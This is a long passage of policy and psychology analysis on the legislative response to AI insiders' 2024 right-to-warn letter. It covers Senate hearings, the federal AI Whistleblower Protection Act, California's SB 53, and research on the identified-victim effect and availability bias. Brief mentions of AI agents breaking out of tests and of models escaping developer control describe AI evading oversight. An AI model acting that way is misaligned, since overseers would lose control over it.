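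Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, asked much more in the letter that Senator Warren's office (2024) published on 8 August. They asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had penalised any of the employees. They also asked for an account of every time a product had bypassed safety procedures. In one known case, GPT-4 was tested in Microsoft's Bing search engine in India in 2022 before OpenAI's safety board had approved the test. Several paragraphs dealt with Altman's investments, including a stake in Reddit whose value rose by $69 million when OpenAI announced a deal with the site.

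Warren and Trahan cited the right-to-warn letter inaccurately. They wrote that the signatories had announced they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". The letter contains no such statement and names OpenAI only beside the signatures. The words closely match Kokotajlo's reason for resigning. The mistake is small and probably came from a newspaper story, but it turned a warning about the AI industry into an accusation against one company.

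All three letters to OpenAI therefore relied heavily on things that had already happened: contracts, a premature test and a rushed launch. This fits the prediction that actual harm attracts more response than future risk, provided that "harm" includes misconduct that caused no physical injury. None of the letters was about a sympathetic victim, which does not fit the idea that legislators need one.

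### The hearing of 17 September 2024

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from insiders on 17 September, 15 weeks after the letter. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses. Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, including when it briefly dismissed Altman. Margaret Mitchell had researched AI ethics at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta. William Saunders did safety research at OpenAI for three years before he resigned in February 2024. He was the only one of the four to have signed the letter.

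Facebook's critics had a much shorter wait, since Haugen testified three weeks after the first articles. Fewer senators also took part this time. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by a researcher who attended, names seven, while 17 attended Haugen's hearing.

Richard Blumenthal chaired both hearings. In his opening statement (reproduced in Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*), he said he feared that Congress would repeat with AI the mistake it had made with social media, where it did too little, too late. The lesson he drew was "don't trust big tech". He introduced Marsha Blackburn as his partner on KOSA, recalled the Senate's lopsided vote for it, and thought that AI legislation could win similar support. Blackburn wanted a federal privacy law first, and asked about Meta's plan to train its AI on British users' posts.

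So the senators presented future risk as a repeat of past harm. This is a sensible way to make a forecast persuasive, since it gives the audience a past case to reason from. But people who learn from the social media case will look for harms of the same kind. Blumenthal's examples of AI harm included fake sexual images of "everyone from Taylor Swift to middle schoolers", cloned voices that swindled the elderly, and foreign interference in elections. He later cited a survey by Thorn, a group that fights child sexual exploitation, in which one in ten preteens and teenagers reported that friends or classmates had used AI to make sexual images of other children. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked about journalists' pay and faked election advertisements. John Kennedy of Louisiana, who remarked that "the American people don't understand what you're talking about", asked whether a chatbot would have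 to tell people that it was one.

Saunders, by contrast, told the subcommittee he thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years, and that many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms. He said OpenAI's newest system could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He also said that, for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other employees steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4.

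At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked for predictions of when AI would match human intelligence. Harris suggested that the date might not matter much, because people worried about bias, fake images or extinction wanted nearly the same laws. Blumenthal agreed, partly because "right now we're seeing some of the abuses", which he found a more convenient reason to legislate than the forecast. But he also accepted the forecast and argued from the size of the future danger, comparing delay to ignoring the next pandemic because it might be a century away.

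Two witnesses explained why preventing harm gets so little credit. Harris recalled an acquaintance at Facebook who avoided teams like his because their best result was that nothing happened, which is hard to put in a performance review. Mitchell said it is similarly hard to win promotion for such work, because nobody can prove that a bad headline would otherwise have appeared. Both were describing companies, but a senator who prevents a disaster has a similar problem at the next election.

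Those at the hearing largely agreed that whistleblowers needed protection. Saunders described the OpenAI exit agreement and asked for whistleblower laws that would cover risks to society as well as suspected crimes. Toner explained that existing protection was uncertain because there were few rules for AI, so an employee who saw something dangerous might be unable to say which law it broke. Blumenthal called this point "really important". He and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, also had a much more ambitious framework that would license developers of high-risk AI and create an independent oversight body, but in September 2024 they had still not published it as a bill.

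### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced a narrower measure on 15 May 2025, just over 11 months after the right-to-warn letter. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, had three Republican sponsors (Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley) and three Democratic ones (Chris Coons, Klobuchar and Schatz). Five of the six had written to OpenAI in the summer of 2024 or questioned the insiders that September. The sixth, Coons, connected the bill with social media. Senator Coons's office (2025) said it would reinforce his Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill to open technology companies' information to regulators and researchers.

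The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It would cover almost any employer, large or small, and would forbid the employer to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise punish someone for reporting any of the following:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a lapse in security that could let someone steal an advanced AI system;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

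An employee would have to prove only that they reasonably believed the danger was real. They could take the report to a regulator, the police, the Attorney General, a member of Congress or a manager with power to act on it. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to a federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A successful claimant would get their job back and twice the pay they had lost. No contract could remove these rights, so an agreement like OpenAI's could not stop a former employee from going to Congress.

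The third category matters most for warnings about the future. Existing protection is patchy. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may cover staff of publicly traded companies, but only if they report fraud against shareholders or a breach of financial rules. Someone who discovers that a model is dangerous may have no violation to report. Federal employees are already protected when they report substantial and specific dangers, and the sponsors were extending that wording to the AI industry.

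*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) illustrates the gap with a hypothetical case. A company's own test shows that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks once a user gets around its safeguards. Under pressure to keep up with competitors, the company adds weak safeguards, releases the model and misrepresents the test results. Nobody has yet suffered an attack, and the company may have broken no law. Grassley's bill would protect an employee from being dismissed for reporting the results to the government, whereas current law quite possibly does not.

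This employee has a test result, a particular model and a known type of attack, which makes the danger specific even though the victims are unknown. The bill requires a specific danger but not an identified victim or any injury, which rules out much of what insiders say in public. Bullock and Arnold think fears of "highly speculative future harms" would probably get no protection. The bill would not protect disclosures to the media or campaign groups either.

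The right-to-warn letter would fail both tests, since the signatories published it and described the dangers only in general terms. Saunders's testimony would do better, because he gave it to a committee of Congress and his claim that hundreds of employees could have stolen GPT-4 is close to the bill's definition of a security vulnerability. His estimate of a 10 per cent chance of something catastrophic would be much harder to defend as "specific". AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, wants the bill to protect public disclosure too when reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent.

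The bill had unusually little opposition. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who was leading an effort to stop states from regulating AI, introduced a companion bill in the House with the Democrat Ted Lieu. In 2025, according to Senator Grassley's office, 22 organisations wrote to Bill Cassidy, chairman of the Senate committee responsible for labour, to support the bill. But the bill did not advance in the months that followed. In May 2026 Bill Sponsor's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed the bill's introduction as the latest action, and in early June PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed the bill as in committee. Supporters tried to pass it that September, after AI agents had broken out of tests.

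### California's SB 53

California moved faster. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, less than 16 months after the letter. It applies to companies that train AI models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to be in the second group in January 2026.

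The act protects any employee who reports that a company has broken the law, including SB 53 itself, for instance by making false statements about its safety precautions or failing to report a serious incident within 15 days. It also protects a smaller group, the "covered employees" responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report dangers where the company has broken no law. That definition could cover much of a company's staff or only its safety team, and a court may have to decide.

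Covered employees must have reasonable cause to believe that there is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. This phrase nearly matches the federal bill's, but the definition of catastrophic risk makes the standard much narrower. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

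Suppose a safety researcher finds that a model will help a criminal shut down the computers of every hospital in a city. The danger is substantial and specific, and the federal bill would very probably cover a report about it. But SB 53 would not count this danger as a catastrophic risk, however many patients might die, because a person is directing the attack. The Institute for Law & AI also points out that SB 53's threshold seems to exclude a risk of 49 deaths, whereas New York's law covers serious danger to one person.

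SB 53 goes beyond the federal bill in one respect, by requiring large developers to run an internal channel through which covered employees can report catastrophic risks anonymously. The company must update the employee every month and its board every quarter. According to the statutory text on FindLaw, a company may not use a contract to prevent covered employees from reporting to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with power to act.

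Set against what the signatories had asked for, the two measures look like this:

| What the signatories asked for | Federal bill (not passed by June 2026) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| No gagging agreements or loss of earned money | Protects reports to government and managers, whatever a contract says | Protects covered employees' reports to government and managers, whatever a contract says |
| An anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body | None | Internal channel at large developers, with quarterly reports to the board |
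| Freedom to raise concerns in public | None | None |
| Protection for publishing confidential information as a last resort | None | None |

Legislators supported a right for insiders to warn the authorities but refused to extend it to warning anyone else. Caution is reasonable, because an employee with a grievance could hand valuable secrets to a competitor and call it a safety disclosure. But Haugen became influential by giving documents to a newspaper, and an AI insider who did the same would get no clear protection from either measure.

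### Was the response muted?

Whether "muted" is a fair description depends partly on how much of this the letter caused. The federal bill seems the most likely result of it. Bullock and Arnold trace the bill to the dispute over OpenAI's exit paperwork, which they say helped convince lawmakers that the law had gaps, and Grassley's office mentions the June 2024 warning when arguing for the bill. But the contracts probably mattered more than the letter. Piper's report came first, Grassley's letter began with the SEC complaint, and his campaign against such agreements began before OpenAI existed.

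A similar hearing would probably have taken place without the letter. The letter contributed to the hearing through Saunders, but the same subcommittee had questioned Altman in May 2023 and already had a framework to promote. Neither Blumenthal nor Saunders mentioned the letter in his opening statement. Blumenthal instead read from the resignation post of Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI.

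SB 53 has the weakest connection. A California Assembly bill analysis traces it to SB 1047, a stricter bill on catastrophic AI risks that State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced before the letter appeared. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. SB 53's whistleblower provisions resemble the signatories' requests, and the letter may well have influenced them, but the resemblance is poor evidence of that because many people were asking for the same thing.

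Those who think the response was weak mostly point to what the laws leave out. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls SB 53 a step forward but warns that its limits may discourage employees with reasonable concerns. The Institute for Law & AI calls the protections a partial success, and notes that the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a trivial sum for a company with revenue in the hundreds of millions. Bullock and Arnold were more impressed by the federal bill, which met almost all of their criteria for a good whistleblower law. In mid-2025 they thought it as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. A year later it had not left committee, which reflects how rarely Congress passes AI laws at least as much as it reflects the bill itself.

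The response was unusually large for an open letter by 13 employees, but it was slower and smaller than the response to Haugen's leak. The first hearing with an insider took five times as long to happen, and the first new bill took months instead of weeks. By June 2026, two years after the letter, neither chamber had voted on the whistleblower bill, whereas the Senate passed KOSA less than three years after Haugen's leak.

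The letter's request for safe ways to speak got a stronger response than its warning about the dangers of AI. Within 16 months one state had partly met the request, and senators from both parties wanted a national version. Congress did very little about the dangers, and the licensing and oversight that Blumenthal and Hawley wanted got no further than a framework that year. Counting action on the request as action on the warning makes the response to the warning look larger than it was.

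It is hard to say how much of that gap comes from the missing victim, because the signatories also offered no documents, no incident and no accusation against a named company. Legislators responded noticeably more energetically to the exit agreements, which gave them a document and a company to blame but hardly any victim to pity. If that pattern is general, an insider with proof of misconduct should be able to move Congress without a named victim, and a forecast alone should be less likely to, even when legislators believe it.

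## Experiments on identified and statistical victims

If the lack of an identified victim partly explains the weak response to the AI warnings, we would expect people to treat identified and statistical victims differently when everything else is equal. We cannot test this by comparing insider disclosures, because they also differ in other ways. Experimenters can come much closer to holding everything else equal by giving people money, changing a few words in a charity's appeal and measuring how much they donate. Early experiments found large differences, but most of the later, larger ones found little or none and are probably more accurate.

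### Victims already chosen

Small and Loewenstein ran the purest test, a laboratory experiment with 76 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. The students sat in groups of ten, and each had $10 in tokens and a number. Half of them then lost their tokens by drawing a card marked "LOSE". Each of the others could give part of their $10 to one of the losers, whom they would know only by number. Some drew the loser's number just before deciding how much to give, and others just after.

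Students who had already drawn a number gave $3.42 on average, and students who had yet to draw one gave $2.12. About the same share in each condition gave nothing, but 46 per cent of those who had drawn a number gave at least half their money, compared with 19 per cent of those who had not. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks because the experimenters assigned whole groups to a condition, so anything peculiar to a session would have affected everyone in it.

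In the housing-charity experiment, 234 people at Pittsburgh's airport, shopping centres and other public places received $5 for filling in a survey, and then a letter from Habitat for Humanity. Donations averaged $2.93 among those who read that the charity had already chosen a family and $2.33 among those who read that it soon would. About 70 per cent of the first group and 57 per cent of the second gave something. If the wording made no difference, a difference in donations this large would still occur by chance about one time in 20, so the result only just meets the usual standard for statistical significance.

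Small and Loewenstein suspected that a determined victim arouses more feeling, but they could not show it. When they gave the two letters to another 42 students and asked how sympathetic and responsible they felt, the answers were much the same for both letters.

### One child or eight

The Israeli psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked in 2005 whether identifying victims makes people more willing to give to groups as well as to individuals. In their second experiment, students at the Hebrew University read about either one sick child or eight sick children who needed a very expensive treatment to survive. Some also saw names, ages and a picture. The students said how much they would give, although nobody collected the money.

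*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) reports the figures from Kogut and Ritov's second experiment. Identifying a single child raised the average pledge from 36 to 53 shekels. Identifying a group of eight seemed to lower it from 45 to 30, though that drop could easily have been chance. Kogut and Ritov concluded that the effect occurs only with a single victim, and their third experiment, which used real money, gave similar results. But the second experiment had only 112 students, about 26 to 30 in each condition, and their pledges varied very widely.

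If the effect is limited to single victims, it fits the politics of platform harm rather poorly. The mothers who sat behind Mark Zuckerberg in January 2024 held up photographs of many children, and on Kogut and Ritov's evidence, a group of identified children should have moved people no more than an unnamed group.

### A named child, statistics, or both

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports the best-known experiments on the effect. The researchers paid people on a university campus in Pennsylvania $5 for a survey about technology, then gave them a letter from Save the Children. One version had a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and said that any donation would go to her. Another gave facts about hunger in Africa, for instance that more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food immediately. In only one of the four experiments, a third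 version contained both.

The 159 people in that experiment gave an average of $2.38 to Rokia, $1.14 in response to the statistics, and $1.43 when they saw both. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story lowered the average gift by almost a dollar. The combined letter is the most like what politicians encounter, because a senator who hears about a particular child has usually heard the statistics as well. The difference between $1.43 and $1.14 was not statistically significant, so even in the experiment that made the effect famous, a named child added little or nothing once people had seen the statistics.

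Small and colleagues also found that deliberation narrowed the gap between gifts to Rokia and gifts in response to statistics, but by making people less generous to Rokia. In their first experiment, with 121 people, half read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. Gifts to Rokia averaged $1.36 among those who read the lesson and $2.83 among those who didn't, while gifts in response to the statistics were similar ($1.26 and $1.17). In another experiment, people who had just done some arithmetic gave Rokia $1.19, and people who had just described their feelings gave her $2.34. Gifts in response to the statistics were about $1.50 in both groups.

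They did not conclude that thought always makes people callous. They cite a study in which people decided who deserved subsidised AIDS treatment. When distracted, liberals gave less help to patients they blamed for their illness than to other patients, but they helped both equally when they could concentrate.

The two letters differ in more than identification, since Rokia is one child with a face, a story and a single need. A donor may also reasonably think that $5 will feed a girl for a while but make no difference to a famine. Small and colleagues call this the "drop in the bucket" explanation, and they ran the arithmetic experiment partly to get around it. The explanation would matter much less in a legislature, because a statute covers everyone at once.

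Even the role of sympathy is unclear. People who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics, but feelings and donations were more closely correlated among those who read about her.

### How large the effect is

In a 2016 meta-analysis, the communication researchers Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average effect size of r = 0.05.

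An effect size compares the difference an experiment makes with how much people differ anyway. The correlation r is 0 when knowing which letter someone read doesn't help predict their donation, and 1 when it predicts the donation exactly. Small and Loewenstein's published figures imply an r of roughly 0.28 in the laboratory and 0.13 for the housing charity. If the true value for the charity were 0.05, the families already chosen would have received about 23 cents more per person than the others, instead of 60. That difference would matter to a charity that sends out a million letters, but an experiment would need over 3,000 people to have a good chance of detecting it, far more than any of the early experiments had.

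Studies that find an effect are published more often than studies that find none. This publication bias exaggerates small effects. Suppose that 20 teams each test an appeal on 100 people, and the appeal does nothing. One team will probably get a large difference by luck and publish it, while most of the others leave their results unpublished. Anyone who reads only the published papers, or averages them, will think the appeal works. A typical sign of publication bias is that large studies find much smaller effects than small ones. In Lee and Feeley's collection, the three studies with the most statistical power found almost no effect. One of them had 12,802 participants and an r of 0.004.

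Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman reanalysed the same collection with methods that allow for missing studies. According to Majumder and colleagues, the three found moderate evidence of publication bias, and their corrected estimate was r = 0.002, which would be a difference of about one cent for the housing charity. They also calculated that the results were about 15 times as likely if the effect did not exist as if it did.

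No correction of this kind can be exact, because nobody knows what the unpublished studies found. An average near zero can also hide a real effect in particular circumstances. Lee and Feeley thought the effect was reliable mainly for a single victim, especially when the appeal asked for money and showed a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for the situation, a description that fits Rokia almost exactly. But they found this pattern in the same published studies, so publication bias could have produced it too.

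### Two failed replications

Maier, Wong and Feldman also repeated two of the experiments with Rokia and found no support for the effect. Their results, as quoted in *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in the online FLoRA Replication Atlas, suggest that identification explained at most 0.3 per cent of the variation in donations.

Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment with 2,003 Americans recruited online in 2019, and kept 1,835 of them under rules set in advance. Participants read that a sick child, or eight sick children, would die unless someone raised $500,000 for a new drug. They then imagined that they had just earned $5 and said how much of it they would give. The 930 people in the four conditions that matched the original pledged almost the same amount in each. They pledged $2.75 to a single identified child, $2.85 to a single unidentified child, and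 $2.72 and $2.70 to the groups.

The main results look like this when the victim (or family) had been identified and when it had not:

| Experiment | People compared | Identified | Not identified | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and Loewenstein, laboratory | 76 | $3.42 | $2.12 | Real |
| Small and Loewenstein, housing charity | 234 | $2.93 | $2.33 | Real |
| Kogut and Ritov, single child | About 54 | 53 shekels | 36 shekels | Imaginary |
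| Small and colleagues, Rokia or statistics | About 106 | $2.38 | $1.14 | Real |
| Majumder and colleagues, single child | 464 | $2.75 | $2.85 | Imaginary |

These replications are strong evidence against large effects like those in the original papers, but much weaker evidence against a tiny one. Maier, Wong and Feldman's replication did not rule out an r of 0.05, which would explain about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in donations, and Majumder and colleagues' sample could also have missed an effect that small. The claim that the effect is exactly zero therefore depends on the reanalysis of the older studies.

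The children's nationality did affect how much the online volunteers gave. Majumder and colleagues told some of them that the identified children were American and others that they were Russian, and the Russian children got noticeably less ($2.22 against $2.80 for groups of eight). Participants were also willing to give as much to save one child as to save eight, although the drug cost the same in both cases. Identifying the children with a name and a blurred picture, however, did not change how much they gave.

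### Defences of the effect

Defenders can fairly object that Maier, Wong and Feldman used imaginary money, because Small and colleagues had counted real dollar bills in sealed envelopes. The same objection to Majumder and colleagues is poor, since Kogut and Ritov's second experiment also used imaginary money. A better objection to that replication is that its scale was too narrow. Kogut and Ritov let students name any sum, while the American participants could choose only whole dollars up to five. In one condition about 36 per cent chose the maximum, so some of them might have pledged more to an identified child if they could, as Majumder and colleagues acknowledge.

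Inattention among online volunteers, another defence, is unlikely to be the whole problem, because the same kind of volunteers show other biases in giving that inattention should also have hidden. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, repeated four older experiments on charity with 1,403 online volunteers and found a clear preference for helping one's own group and for charities that seemed to waste less.

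Maier, Wong and Feldman's study was also a far replication, meaning that it changed a good deal about the original, so a failure to replicate may reflect those changes. Majumder and colleagues stayed closer to their original and call theirs a close replication, although they too changed the country, the currency and the way of asking.

The effect might also depend on mood. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that people in a bad mood gave more to identified victims than to unidentified ones, while people in a good mood did not. People at a hearing about dead children are unlikely to be in a good mood, so this version of the effect could still hold in politics. But other researchers would need to replicate it in a large study before anyone should rely on it.

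Feldman took part in the reanalysis and in both failed replications, so they are not fully independent of one another. In a signed review of someone else's research plan, he wrote that he had come to the subject "hoping to find a solid phenomenon" but that the evidence had changed his mind. Other teams, however, have reached similar results. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports that appeals about one victim and appeals about many were equally effective at raising donations, offers to volunteer and support for policies. It is one of the few experiments to measure anything political.

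*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, a set of four experiments published in 2024, is perhaps the most informative because it distinguishes people's feelings from their donations. Identified victims produced stronger feelings but not reliably larger donations, even though the researchers used materials that had worked before. In the original experiment with Rokia, donations rose but reported feelings did not. If the newer result is right, identified victims could evoke more sympathy at a hearing without changing how anyone votes.

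No later replication has reversed these findings. In August 2026 the FLoRA Replication Atlas listed one attempt to replicate the Rokia experiments and one to replicate Kogut and Ritov's (FLoRA Replication Atlas, *The "identified victim" effect*), and it classed both as failures. It listed no replication of Maier, Wong and Feldman's own study (FLoRA Replication Atlas, *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*). The atlas relies partly on researchers to report attempts it has missed, so it may be incomplete.

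Photographs and stories may still have an effect that names do not. Majumder and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which adding a photograph raised donations. In *Of Facts and Faces*, Seubert, Micheli and Böckler-Raettig ran four experiments with 436 people, who watched someone break a norm and could spend their own resources on punishing the offender or compensating the victim. According to an earlier summary, *Of facts and faces*, participants spent more, especially on compensation, when the victim in a photograph looked straight at them, but a name and a personal fact about the victim or the offender made no difference. This agrees with Reed and colleagues' experiments on bills, where the victim's story raised support and the name alone did not. The photographs at the Zuckerberg hearing may therefore have helped KOSA's supporters more than the names did.

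### Identified wrongdoers

An insider's disclosure can also identify a culprit. In *The Devil You Know* (2005), Small and Loewenstein found that people punished identified wrongdoers more than equivalent unidentified ones, even when identification gave no meaningful information about the person. Participants' self-reported anger accounted for the difference. Small and Loewenstein proposed that any identified person, good or bad, arouses stronger feelings than an unidentified one.

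Anger at an identified wrongdoer may explain the response to Haugen better than sympathy does. Her documents identified no victims, but they identified a company with a famous chief executive, and within weeks senators were comparing it with the tobacco industry. The right-to-warn letter accused nobody in particular, and the senators who wrote to OpenAI in 2024 focused on the company's conduct. However, the wrongdoers in the experiment were individuals, and a corporation may not provoke the same anger.

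Theresa Blanke and Mathias Twardawski planned a stricter test, using pickpocketing, in *Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*. It is a registered report, a format in which reviewers approve the method before the researchers collect any data, which removes much of the scope for publication bias. As Conry-Murray (2024) summarises in *Punishing Offenders*, they predict that people who imagine themselves as the victim will punish a thief more harshly if they know his name and face. They expect onlookers to punish an identified thief less harshly, because they come to see him as a person. The plan won approval in September 2024, before any data existed, so these predictions should not count as findings.

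If they are right about onlookers, identification could help a company. Legislators are usually onlookers, unless they imagine their own children on Instagram. Conry-Murray also mentions a 2019 study of sexual harassment in which people judged identified perpetrators more kindly and identified victims, particularly women, more harshly. A parent who lets a committee use a daughter's name therefore risks strangers looking for faults in the child or the family.

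### Who gets the blame in news reports

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar had found something similar in experiments on television news, collected in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991). He distinguished episodic reports, which show a particular case, from thematic reports, which describe a problem in general terms. An episodic report on poverty might follow one unemployed man through his day, while a thematic one might explain how the poverty rate had risen. Iyengar showed people news recordings that differed in one report, then asked them who was responsible for the problem it covered.

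Viewers who saw thematic reports on poverty tended to hold society and the government responsible, while those who saw episodic reports were more likely to blame poor people themselves. The pattern varied by issue, and the type of report made little difference for unemployment.

These experiments cast doubt on the common explanation, which assumes that a victim's story makes people demand government action. Iyengar's work suggests that it may make them less likely to do so. A report about one girl who spent all night on her phone leads readers to ask where her parents were. A leaked survey in which large numbers of girls describe the same experience makes parental neglect a much less plausible explanation and directs attention to the app. Haugen's percentages might therefore have directed blame towards Facebook more effectively than a single tragedy would have.

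Reed and colleagues' experiments on bills seem to contradict this, since the victim's story increased support for legislation. The results may differ because Iyengar's viewers had to work out for themselves who was responsible, whereas people reading a bill already have a remedy and only need to be convinced that it is necessary. If so, a victim's story is more useful to a campaign that already has a bill than to one still looking for a solution. KOSA's supporters had a bill by February 2022, before most of the parents' campaign. The insiders who signed the right-to-warn letter had requests for companies but no bill, so a victim's story might have helped them less than the common explanation implies.

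### From donors to legislators

It is uncertain whether these findings apply to legislators. The participants were students, shoppers and online volunteers who gave away a few dollars in private, within minutes, and never had to justify it. Legislators spend other people's money or impose duties on companies. They do so in public, after months of lobbying, and have to defend their votes at the next election. Their staff also prepare briefings that contain the numbers. In Small and colleagues' experiments, seeing the numbers and thinking analytically each removed most of Rokia's advantage, which is some reason to expect a weaker effect among legislators.

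Politicians, like donors, can make irrational decisions. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision problems to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their answers with those of ordinary citizens. The politicians were at least as prone to several common errors. They were more inclined than citizens to persist with a failing project because of what it had already cost, and to stick with a policy when the question presented it as the status quo. The wording of a question also strongly affected the risks they would take. None of these tasks involved an identified victim, so the study does not show how a senator would react to a photograph of one. The preference for the status quo may be more relevant to AI legislation, since a bill against a future danger always departs from the status quo.

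Legislators also respond to what they think voters and journalists care about. A senator who is unmoved by a photograph may still act because it led the evening news. Donation experiments don't measure this indirect effect. Byrd and Białek (2021), one of the studies that Majumder and colleagues list, came a little closer to public policy. It tested whether identified victims made people follow public health recommendations and found no strong support for that effect.

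The most serious gap for a comparison with AI is that all the donation experiments described here concern people who already need help. Rokia is hungry now, and so are the millions in the statistics. The families on the housing charity's list are badly housed whether or not the charity has chosen among them. The experiments therefore don't compare harm that has happened with harm that may happen later. Even a perfect replication of the identifiable-victim effect would not show how much of the weak response to the AI warnings was due to the harm being in the future.

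*Beneficiary effects in prosocial decision making* (2023), a review of research on whom people prefer to help, treats nearness in time, youth and innocence as influences separate from identifiability. An unnamed 14-year-old who has developed an eating disorder is young, innocent and already suffering, which is a good reason to expect sympathy for the teenagers in Haugen's statistics even if identification has no effect. The possible victims in the right-to-warn letter are of all ages, and most have not yet been harmed.

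## Availability and the judgement of risk

Donations are a rough measure of how much people care about a harm. A legislator deciding whether to prevent a harm also needs to know how likely it is, and people often judge that by availability, the ease with which examples come to mind. If availability explains the response to insiders, platform harms should seem likely because most people can recall some, and an AI catastrophe should seem unlikely because nobody can recall one. The original experiments found large effects, but they tested judgements about letters and lists of names. The evidence on real dangers is less clear, and almost all of it concerns dangers that have already killed people.

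### Letters and famous names

Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appeared more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, and a typical text contains twice as many words with K in third place as in first. But 105 of the 152 chose first place for most of the letters, and the typical estimate was that first place was twice as common. People can quickly list words that begin with K, such as "king" and "kitchen", but they have to work to think of words like "bake", so words that begin with K seem more common. Paying people for accuracy made no difference.

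Another of their studies measured recall separately from judgement. People listened to a recording of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. One group wrote down the names they remembered, on average 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. A second group, of 99 people, judged whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. This study is closer to politics than the one about letters, because fame, like heavy news coverage, makes an example easier to remember without making it more common.

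### Judging what kills people

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, looked for the same error in judgements about death. They told a group of students in Oregon that motor accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and asked how many died of each of 40 other causes. They also went through 184 days of the local newspaper from 1975 and counted the deaths it reported. Some of their results were as follows:

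| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Students' average estimate | Deaths in the local newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 0 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 1 |
| Fire | 7,380 | 3,814 | 94 |
| Drowning | 7,380 | 1,989 | 47 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |

The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few wild guesses.

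The students greatly overestimated deaths from botulism and underestimated deaths from diabetes by a factor of 18, but these errors are weak evidence for availability. People who are unsure of a number tend to guess somewhere in the middle, so they overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. Comparing causes that kill about the same number of people is more informative. Fire and drowning killed equally many people, but the newspaper reported twice as many deaths by fire, and the students' estimate for fire was nearly twice as high. Tornadoes killed slightly fewer people than lightning, but the students estimated that tornadoes killed five times as many.

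Lichtenstein and colleagues warned another group of students that publicity and vivid memories could mislead them, and asked them to allow for this. These students' answers were no better than those of students who got no warning.

### Newspapers or acquaintances

The usual reading of these results is that the press distorts people's sense of risk, because newspapers report murders and ignore diabetes. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, objected that researchers had used availability to explain results after the fact, without testing specific predictions from it. They also noted that "availability" covered two different processes. Someone comparing heart attacks with breast cancer might count the cases among their family, friends and acquaintances, or might go by how familiar each cause feels, which depends on how often they have encountered its name.

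They tested both processes on German statistics, using how often each cause appeared in print as a proxy for familiarity. They also tested two explanations that do not involve availability. In one, people keep a fairly accurate running tally of the dangers they hear about, but their estimates drift towards the average. This explanation and the one based on counting personal cases fitted people's answers best, and almost equally well.

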